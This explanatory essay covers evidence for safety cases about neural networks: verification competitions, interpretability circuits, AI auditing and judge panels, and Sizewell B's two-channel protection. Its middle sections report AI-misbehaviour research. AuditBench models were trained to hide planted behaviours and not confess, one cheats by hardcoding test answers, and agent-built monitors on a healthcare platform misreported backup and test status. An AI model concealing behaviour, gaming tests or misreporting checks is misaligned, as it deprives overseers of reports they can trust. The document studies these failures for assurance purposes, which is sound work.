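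Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks. The methods are still improving. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, described a new technique that could cut the running time for one kind of control problem by more than half.

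The largest network in the 2026 competition classifies photographs and has 138 million weights, but some of the tasks set for it change only a single pixel. Six classifiers that researchers trained specifically to be easy to verify give a better idea of what verifiers can do. One sorts tiny images into ten categories and was right on 83.5 percent of 10,000 test images. For 66 percent of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the network gives the right answer and still does when every colour value shifts by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand shifts of up to 8 steps, accuracy was 57 percent and the proved share 35 percent. Ordinary networks exceed 95 percent accuracy on the same images, so making a network provable greatly reduces its accuracy. Across all six classifiers, the verifier ran out of time on 5 percent of the images, with almost 17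 minutes allowed for each.

These methods are far from able to verify language models. The competition included two small transformers, the type of network that language models use, with roughly 70,000 weights each, whereas a leading language model has billions. Another benchmark covers classifiers for chatbot safety, including one that recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the separate language model that first converts each sentence into a list of numbers.

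### The specification gap

A reviewer wants to know that the runway network finds the runway in any real image. Stating this exactly would require the same description of a runway that nobody could write for the low-level requirements, and making the verifier faster will not produce one.

Researchers therefore prove related properties that they can write down. The most common is stability, meaning that the answer for a particular photograph stays the same under small changes. The changes in the 2026 competition were often very small, and in one benchmark a camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre. In another benchmark, an object detector passed if at least one of its boxes still identified the right object.

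Proving that a network is stable around known photographs does not help with the unpainted runway. Erasing a white number changes hundreds of pixels by perhaps 140 steps out of 255, and the proof covers only shifts of 2 steps. A stable network can also be wrong, since it can give the same incorrect position for every version of an image.

A benchmark about an aircraft steering along a taxiway comes closer to proving the property people want. Researchers joined the steering network to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can then check a rule for a range of positions. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but it may not cover real ones. For example, it doesn't cover images of worn taxiway lines if the generator only produces fresh ones.

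Defenders of verification rightly reply that proofs of partial properties still rule out whole classes of failure. A tiny colour image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions. One proof can cover all of them, which no amount of testing could do. For ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical quantities and the rule governs the manoeuvre itself, so the proved property is close to the safety requirement. For the runway network, the value of a stability proof depends on how many of the network's failures in service would come from slight image noise, and on how many images in service resemble those in the proof. The proof provides neither figure, so checking the target of 1 failure in 10,000 landings still requires counting failures over many landings.

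### Faulty verifiers and proof certificates

The tools that verify neural networks are large programs built for speed, and they have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, so a tool has to be right more than 15 times in 16 to finish above zero. When the answer to a task isn't known in advance, the organisers can catch a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the rule. They therefore include some tasks with known answers. In one set, the designers planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, and a tool that reports a proof for one of these has a bug. These tests matter more now that AI can write the tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent.

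Checking the verifiers themselves would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). One alternative is to check the mathematics of the bounding method separately from the program. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) sets out to automate this check for networks of any shape. The other alternative is to divide the work as Lean does, so that the verifier writes out a proof certificate and a much simpler program checks it. For the two-pixel network, the certificate could be the last two columns of the table. The checker would redo the arithmetic and confirm that the two halves cover the whole range, without using any information about how the verifier chose where to split.

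A certificate is only as trustworthy as its checker. The verifier Marabou produces certificates, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have since built a checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first such checker for neural networks.

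A correct certificate can also miss errors caused by rounding. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds after every operation, so its output can depend on the order of operations. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware. These networks misled every verifier they tested. An honest developer would not build such a network, but the proof for the runway network would still have to account for rounding on the aircraft's computer.

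## Interpretability tools and AI reviewers

A proof that the runway network is stable does not explain how the network finds a runway. Two other lines of work try to make it possible to review the evidence by reading it. Interpretability researchers translate a network's internal activity into terms a person can follow, which would help with weights that people cannot understand by reading them. Developers also use AI systems to read code and documents that people could understand but that are too long for them to read.

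### Tracing a circuit

A single unit inside a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of the active units explains little. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing, which avoids this problem by using a replacement model.

Researchers replace part of each layer of a model with a substitute trained to give the same output. The substitute has many more units than the original part, called features, and only a few of them are active at once. A rarely active feature often stands for something recognisable, and researchers find out what by collecting the inputs that activate it most. They then run one input through the model with the substitutes in place and note which features are active. They calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation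 by the weight of the connection between them. Finally, they delete the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph from input to output.

Suppose engineers trace how the runway network processes one photograph. A feature for white numerals has an activation of 5 and a connection of weight 0.6 to the output "runway starts here", so it contributes 3. A feature for two long converging edges has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 1. Three quarters of the evidence for the runway's position comes from the painted numerals. Engineers could learn this even if nobody had thought of unpainted runways, much as the reviewer of the spoiler code came across the 60-knot line.

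However, the graph describes the replacement model, not the original model that the aircraft carries. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model. Switching off a feature in the original and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction tests for this. In the runway example, removing the numeral feature should lower the output by about 3 if the graph is right.

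### Whether the explanations are complete and correct

A circuit is the part of a network that supposedly does a particular task. Researchers usually test one by replacing the activity of everything outside it, often with its average over many inputs, and measuring how well the circuit performs alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines two scores:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything replaced) / (full model − everything replaced)

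completeness = (model without the circuit − everything replaced) / (full model − everything replaced)

If the full model scores 10, the circuit alone 9, the model without the circuit 3, and the model with everything replaced 2, faithfulness is 7/8 and completeness is 1/8. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applies these scores to image classifiers, cautions that they reflect only the final performance. A circuit could therefore score well without working the way the model does.

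In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. In their main example, the early language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" with one of the two names. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand, and its faithfulness was 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5 percent of the sentences GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit must have answered the other 84.8 percent of those sentences correctly, so it explains a more accurate model than GPT-2. Three kinds of automatically found circuits had the same weakness. Across all four, agreement ranged from 97.3 to 99.5 percent on GPT-2's correct answers and from 11.4 to 41.7 percent on its errors.

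An average score can easily hide this. GPT-2 made 225 mistakes on one set of 26,000 sentences, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with it 99.1 percent of the time. If a runway network fails once in 10,000 landings, a circuit could miss every failure and still agree with the network on 99.99 percent of landings.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap. On a set of science questions, 38 percent of the examples used to find one circuit were errors, yet the circuit reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's correct choices and only 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. Some of the errors were close decisions, which any simplification is likely to change. When Zhang and colleagues compared only equally close decisions, several gaps narrowed, but the gap on the two-name task remained.

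The circuit had left out parts of the network that cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 components to the hand-made circuit, it reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors instead of 14.2 percent, and lost only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on correct answers. But every addition makes a circuit harder to read. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a general trade-off between a circuit's size and its faithfulness. An automatic circuit for the two-name task with 402 connections reproduced 11.8 percent of the errors, while one with 6,498 connections reproduced 41.7 percent.

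*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by almost the same team, tests whether the faithfulness score picks the better of two explanations. It compares circuits of equal size and treats the one that matches the model's answers more often on new prompts as better. The worse circuit scored higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Part of the reason is that replacing everything outside a circuit gives it inputs it would never receive in the working model, and these inputs disrupt some circuits more than others. When the researchers restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases of this misranking, the better circuit scored higher in 96. Their test of which circuit is better also involves replaced signals, so it does not directly measure the undisturbed mechanism either.

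Given these results, circuits are much better for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. If a graph of the runway network shows a strong link from painted numbers to the output, engineers can erase the numbers from a photograph and check whether the output changes. If the graph shows no such link, the network may still rely on the numbers through parts that the circuit omits.

Reading the graphs is also slow, so some tools have a language model describe the results in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) compared such descriptions with the underlying analysis of which input words mattered. The comparison confirmed 181 of 204 statements, so about one in nine failed. It did not test whether the analysis itself was right.

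### Auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

Safety reviewers need to know whether these tools help to find faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's interests or praise reserved for researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

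| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the network's internals | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second AI writes many prompts that make the model produce the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings for the model's own answers | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
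| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The five interpretability tools, which use the network's internals, raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than 3 points on models with stronger training against confession. In one model, the investigator found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, in 8 of 16 with a tool that splits the network's activity into features, and in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

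The investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The feature tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Some of the disappointing results may therefore be due to the investigator, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

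A safety case could not use these success rates as detection rates, because the investigator always made ten guesses. It would also make ten about a sound model, and somebody would have to check them all. Even if those checks confirmed every correct guess and dismissed every wrong one, an investigator that succeeds 35.5 percent of the time would reduce a 20 percent chance of a flaw only to 14 percent, by the formula for adversarial reviews.

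### AI reviewers of safety arguments

A language model can read a 500-box safety argument in minutes. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models on four published arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. They reviewed each argument against four criteria from the notation's standard: whether a reader can follow the links between claims and evidence, the structure is sound, the wording is clear and complete, and the argument survives attempts to defeat it. The test used three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

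Each review included a mark from 1, for a perfect argument, to 5. The average marks were similar, mostly around 3, but the models disagreed about what mark each argument deserved. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, nine of the twelve results were slightly negative and the highest was 0.15.

In the safety case for an infusion pump that delivers painkillers to patients, two claims had the same label, G3. The claim that the design mitigated the danger of giving too much of the drug had no support, while the claim about giving too little did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported claim, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and duplicate labels, or reported problems that did not exist. They also objected to documents that the argument cited but the researchers had not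 supplied, as a careful human reviewer might.

Detailed instructions made the reviews much more specific, but nobody knows how many real flaws the reviews caught, because there was no agreed list of the arguments' flaws to check them against. Instead, a researcher rated each review for how informative, coherent and useful it was. A review can score well on all three and still miss the most dangerous flaw. Planting known flaws in the arguments would have let the researcher measure what share the reviews caught.

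### A healthcare platform that agents wrote and reviewed

AI agents already review software that is in real use. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) follows a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for an American healthcare practice. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written it. One agent wrote the code, and another, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed each change. Other agents audited larger parts of the system. The operator tried out changes on a private copy and approved everything that went into service. The agents had no access to patients' data.

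She could see whether a scheduling page worked, but she depended on the agents' checks for anything hidden, and several of these misled her. Backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks passed and the other 10 never ran, the pass rate would be 100 percent. In the most damaging case, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

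The operator's best defence was to recreate a known failure and confirm that the relevant test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla also found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items in published security standards. This shows that the checks addressed most of the right subjects, but not that they worked. The study covered one operator and one platform, and it did not count the faults that the checks missed. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults it did.

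### How many independent judges a panel is worth

As a precaution, reviewers can ask several AI models and accept the majority's verdict, but the value of doing so depends on how often the models err on the same cases. Shared errors are also a problem for AI-written programs.

To measure this, researchers give the judges items with known answers and record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict. The correlation between two judges' records, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging the records of k independent judges divides the variance by k. If the average correlation between pairs is φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The panel therefore carries as much information as n independent judges, where

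n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases. Kohli calculates that independent models would have been wrong in about 0.02 percent.

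*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges on choosing the better of two answers. The judges were five smaller models, each used with two styles of instruction. Their average correlation was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

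| Average correlation of errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.08 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The limit is 1/φ. At the correlation Kohli measured, even a million judges would not be worth three independent ones.

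A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. On the same 400 pairs of answers, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, and that of the ten smaller judges 60.3 percent, counting ties as errors. The effective number can also mislead when only some of the judges share a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing some of the reference answers. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's verdicts had become less reliable.

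Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. When used as judges, models overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

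A different design of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models made the same mistake in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. Passing the cases Jev was unsure about to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

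### Who reviews the reviewer

If an AI reviewer can be wrong, somebody has to check it. A second AI reviewer can also be wrong, and a third would need checking too. Ferris and Bonilla saw this problem on a small scale, where each new monitor gave the operator another thing to judge.

Defenders of AI review can reply that planting flaws ends the regress, because it measures the reviewer's detection rate without relying on another reviewer. This suits AI reviewers especially well because they can start afresh on each test, whereas a human team cannot retake a test once it knows the answer. The AuditBench investigator started afresh each time and completed more than 11,000 audits. A developer could plant 1,000 flaws in safety arguments or code and measure the detection rate precisely within days.

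The reply is sound but incomplete, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, for AI reviewers as for human ones. In AuditBench, the average success rate depended heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. It was 51.3 percent for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession, and 22.2 percent for models that had learned from examples and had stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the rate for a behaviour that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the training that plants them changes only a small part of the network.

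Calibration also fails when the reviewer has the same blind spots as the system that did the work. Suppose an agent writes code with 100 faults, checks it, and removes the 80 it can recognise. A reviewer based on the same model may find 80 percent of the flaws that engineers plant but almost none of the 20 that remain, because the agent has already removed the ones this model can recognise. A reviewer with the same measured rate but unrelated blind spots would find about 16. To detect this difference, developers would have to calibrate on faults that real agents missed and that people or accidents later revealed.

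A measured rate also goes out of date, so Hossain and colleagues advise rechecking a panel against trusted examples whenever the judges or the task change. The problem is harder when a reviewer can tell planted flaws from real work, because any model that recognises a test may score better on it than it would on real work. Testing the reviewer on more planted flaws would not remove this risk.

Human reviewers have all these weaknesses to some degree. They miss a large share of faults, and their errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI panel on the same three sets of questions. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the majority of the same 100 people defined the correct answers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, a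 typical human rater agreed with the other raters more closely than any of the three main language models did on four of six sets of material. On one set, the typical rater agreed with them less closely than all three models did.

Code readers in the 1985 NASA experiment also had a fair idea of how much they had missed. AI judges have some of this ability. Jev's confidence helped predict its errors on six of the seven sets of material with graded scales. But when Jev was most confident and wrong, the other models were nearly always wrong too, so a second AI opinion would rarely have exposed the mistake.

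Few studies compare human and AI reviewers on the same planted flaw. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools uncovered the hidden objective that three of Anthropic's four human teams had found earlier. This comparison covers one flaw in one model, and the human teams had already shown that the flaw could be found.

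## Combining evidence and adding a simple guard

When no substitute for human inspection is good enough alone, a developer can combine several. For example, a developer can submit the findings of an AI reviewer that misses half of the flaws in a safety case, together with training records and test results. Another option is to put a guard beside the unreadable component. A guard is a simple component that reviewers can read and that checks or overrides the complicated one during use.

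### Two lines of evidence with a shared weakness

Suppose a claim about the runway network has two lines of evidence behind it, and either would be enough if sound. Each has a 0.1 chance of being unsound, meaning it seems to support the claim but does not. If the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

Now suppose that half of each line's 0.1 comes from a shared cause. For example, the people who collected the training images and the people who chose the test landings may have worked from the same table of conditions, which left out unpainted runways. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.05 and spoils both lines. Otherwise, each line has a chance of about 0.053 of being unsound for its own reasons, which keeps its total at 0.1. The chance that both are unsound is

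0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The second line of evidence roughly halved the doubt, when it should have removed nine tenths of it. A third line with the same weakness would remove almost none of the doubt that remains.

| Share of each line's doubt that has a common cause | Both of two lines unsound | All of three lines unsound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
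| All | 10% | 10% |

This arithmetic applies only when each line of evidence could support the claim alone, which is often not the case. A count of clean landings doesn't support the claim if the marking program is faulty, so a safety case needs both the count and evidence that the marking program is sound. If each has a 0.1 chance of being unsound, with no shared cause of failure, the chance that at least one is unsound is 0.19.

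### Sizewell B's protection software

Sizewell B is a nuclear reactor on the Suffolk coast that entered service in 1995. Its primary protection system is a set of computers that shut the reactor down if they detect a dangerous condition. The software has about 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) write in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that it is much more complex than a simple shutdown would require, because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare channels.

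The regulator, then called the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, would not let the software operate without an acceptable safety case. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing, according to Hansard, the official record. The British Computer Society called the program too long and complex to be completely reliable in an open letter reported by The Independent. It suggested upgrading the reactor's secondary protection system, which uses no computers. The inspectorate thought the letter raised no new safety issues, according to Hansard (1993).

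Westinghouse, which had designed the system, did its own checking first. Ulbrich (2024), in *Fallstudie*, a university lecture on the reactor, describes five further checks:

- The engineering firm NNC reviewed the requirements, specifications, code and data.
- Nuclear Electric, the operator, checked the design against the system requirements.
- TA Consultancy Services analysed the source code with MALPAS, a set of tools from a British defence laboratory.
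- Nuclear Electric also used MALPAS to confirm that the compiled program matched the source code.
- Rolls-Royce and Associates ran about 55,000 randomly generated tests.

The MALPAS analysts took one procedure at a time, starting with those that called no others, and compared what it computed with the design documents. Basili and Selby's code readers had done much the same with small programs in their heads. Ward's *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (1993) called the work retrospective because Westinghouse had already written the software. British engineers still use the method. In 2020 Atkins won the job of checking the protection software for the Hinkley Point C reactors with MALPAS, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020).

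The five checks took an estimated 250 person-years, and Westinghouse had already put in about as many. At the speed of Lucent's code inspections, one person would need a little over a year to inspect 100,000 lines, so the checks took roughly 200 times as much work as a single ordinary inspection.

Some of these checks can find faults that others miss. Source code analysis cannot reveal a fault that the compiler introduces, but comparing the source with the compiled program can. Analysis can also find faults that tests would almost never trigger. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes a mature, widely used industrial control system whose processor copies its clock in two halves. If the clock ticks over between the halves, the copy is wrong, like reading the minutes at 9:59 and the hour at 10:00 and getting 10:59. Stroud calculates that this would happen about once in 21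 years on a device that reads its clock once a second, but every four months in a plant with 60 such devices. If each of 55,000 tests read the clock once, the chance of any of them triggering the fault would be about 1 in 12,000.

The analysis still depended on people. The tool reported 2,462 possible defects, which analysts reduced to eight significant ones, six of them timing conflicts. Stroud stresses that this sorting takes skill, and that analysts working on another company's code need the supplier's help.

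The Sizewell B checks also shared a weakness. If a requirement was wrong, a program that implemented it faithfully would pass the MALPAS analysis and the comparison with the compiled code. It would also pass the random tests if the testers took their expected results from the same requirement. Only someone who questioned the requirement could find the mistake, so five checks might be little better than one at catching this kind of error.

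Littlewood and Rushby report that nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was free of faults, so the requirement was only that its probability of failure on each demand be no more than 1 in 1,000. Passing all 55,000 random tests would by itself support a limit of about 1 in 12,000 with 99 percent confidence, so the weaker requirement left room for doubt about the tests.

Ulbrich gives a stricter figure, 1 in 1,000 for each of the system's four channels and 1 in 10,000 for all four together. Extra channels help when a circuit breaks, but copies of one program can all contain the same fault, so the weaker figure is the safer one for software. An official study group was similarly cautious about software in general. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), calls the levels of reliability that anyone can demonstrate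 for software "quite modest". It also urges the organisations involved at Sizewell B to record what they had learned while people still remembered it.

### Bought-in devices with no source code

British nuclear regulation still requires more than one line of evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), divides the evidence into two "legs". The supplier has to show that its production was excellent, and people independent of the supplier then have to examine the finished product, preferably by different methods.

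ONR wants both legs to be sound, so a reviewer should not multiply the doubts about each together, as if one sound leg were enough. The independent leg is partly a test of the other, so if its checks find many faults, the operator must correct them and also go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere. An analysis that makes up for a weakness in production cannot also serve as the independent check unless the second use is suitably different, for example with another tool.

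These rules are hardest to follow for smart devices, such as sensors and relays with a small processor inside. Nuclear operators buy them from manufacturers who sell mainly to other industries and treat the source code as a trade secret. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to get the code, whatever the device's safety class. If those efforts fail, what happens next depends on how much safety relies on the device.

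| Safety class | Strongest claim ONR normally accepts | If the source code remains unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (lowest) | 1 failure in 100 demands | The device may be acceptable with a broad set of other checks, such as extra testing |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | Statistical testing may be appropriate, with a justification for doing without the code |
| 1 (highest) | 1 in 10,000 | Accepted practice calls for rigorous analysis of the code |

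The other checks include laboratory tests of the device, maintenance records, data from earlier users and the manufacturer's track record. Some gaps in the production evidence are easy to fill. For example, if the manufacturer has no formal staff development programme, a review of its engineers' qualifications may be enough. For the least demanding uses, an operator may rely on a report from an accredited test house after checking that it covers the intended use.

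The system works well enough for companies to use it. Westinghouse tried its own procedure on three devices, one for each class, and ONR accepted the procedure. But Rousse (2025), in *COTS computer-based devices*, calls approving bought-in devices an ongoing challenge for British operators.

The sensible part of this practice is that when the code is withheld, an operator can usually make only a weaker claim or has to pay for thousands of tests. A neural network would be in a worse position than a smart sensor, because even an operator who had its weights could not analyze them the way source code can be analyzed. Treating the network as a device whose code is permanently unavailable would keep it out of the highest class unless something else backed it up.

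### Littlewood and Rushby's result

Sizewell B has a hard-wired secondary protection system, much simpler than the primary one, that can shut the reactor down by itself if the primary system fails. *Sizewell B* (Ford, 1993) quotes the operating company's press officer, who said that if the computers raised the reactor's power instead of shutting it down, the secondary system would cut in and no operator could override it.

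Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels, because the same demands may be hard for both, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. Littlewood had worked on this problem at Sizewell B in the early 1990s, and he and Rushby found that a different multiplication is valid if the second channel is simple enough that it might be perfect. "Perfect" means that it will never fail in a way that matters to safety, however long it runs. Their result is

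P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

To see why, suppose engineers have built and checked 100 guards in the same way, and one has a fault. In the worst case, the faulty guard fails every time the main channel does. If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands, a system with the faulty guard also fails once in 1,000, and a system with any of the other 99 never fails. The average failure rate across the 100 systems is 1 in 100,000. The difficulty of individual demands does not affect this result, because whether a guard has a fault does not change from one demand to the next.

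The average can be falsely reassuring because the operator has only one design of guard. If that design is faulty, every copy has the fault, and the whole fleet may fail at the main channel's rate. The product measures how confident a reviewer should be before knowing whether the design is faulty.

The system also needs a safe state, such as reactor shutdown, that either channel can bring about alone. The two channels must share very little machinery. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that explains the result to engineers, adds that the system needs a perfect way to recognise when the main channel has failed.

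In practice, reviewers have to estimate both probabilities, and one mistake could make both estimates wrong. If the engineers misunderstood what counts as dangerous, the main channel may be worse than it looks and the guard may be faulty too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a shared cause and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

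where P_A and P_B are now the reviewers' estimates. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the limit is about 2 in 100,000. Cutting the guard's chance of imperfection tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, only reduces this to 1.1 in 100,000, because C is now most of the total.

This is a problem for the original claim at Sizewell B. ONR recalls that the two protection systems together had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, typically 1 in 1,000 for the primary multiplied by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. Littlewood and Rushby cite a recommendation in British nuclear practice that nobody should claim a probability of shared failure below 1 in 100,000. With that value for C, the combined probability of failure would be about 100 times the claimed figure. They think C could plausibly be 1 in 10 million for such a system, but even that would double the claimed figure.

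ONR accepts the general approach, but for functions that need a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, it normally expects the backup to be a simple hardware system. It may allow two different computer systems as a special case, although it considers how to prove their independence an open problem.

Reviewers also have little experience estimating the probability that a component is perfect. For a formally verified guard, Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they admit that the idea is new and that they don't really know what values reviewers would assign in practice. If the final checks reveal a fault, the guard can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel rather than repair it.

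### A guard for the runway network

Many airports have radio beams that mark the runway centreline. A guard for the runway network could compare the network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline with the radio receiver's. If the two differed by too much for half a second, the guard would withdraw the network's position and warn the pilot, who could climb away and try again. The network's target covers only errors without a warning, so a wrong position that the guard withdraws in time is not a failure.

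Aviation engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. The guard might need 40 lines of code, about as many as the spoiler function, and reviewers could trace each line to a requirement in the usual way. But reading the code would not be enough to show that it is perfect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the code contains a dangerous fault, and that two readers together would find such a fault two times in three. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault is still about 3.6 percent. A program this short is also a good candidate for a machine-checked proof, and some tools can generate a monitor automatically from a formal statement of the rule it must enforce.

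Suppose all these checks bring the chance of an imperfect guard down to 1 in 100, and the network fails in 1 landing in 1,000. The product is 1 in 100,000, so shared causes could add another 9 in 100,000 before the total exceeded the target of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the network meets the weaker limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 landings without a failure, instead of the 46,050 needed to show 1 in 10,000. The fleet of 50 aircraft could make them in about two weeks. A second neural network would not have reduced the number of landings needed.

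The guard can also catch faults that nobody has thought of. The radio signal does not depend on paint, so the guard could catch a sideways error on an unpainted runway even if every engineer had overlooked such runways. But it would miss an error along the runway, for example if the network put the near end 200 metres too far away. To catch that, the guard would need a second comparison, perhaps with the radio beam that marks the descent path.

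Radio guidance also has errors, which limit how small a mistake the guard can catch. Suppose the network should be accurate to 5 metres and the radio position to 4. They can differ by up to 9 metres when both are working properly, so a guard that must never raise a false alarm has to tolerate a difference of 9 metres. Such a guard is certain to catch only network errors of more than 13 metres. A threshold of 1 metre would catch every network error above 5 metres, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the network was exactly right and the radio position was 2 metres out.

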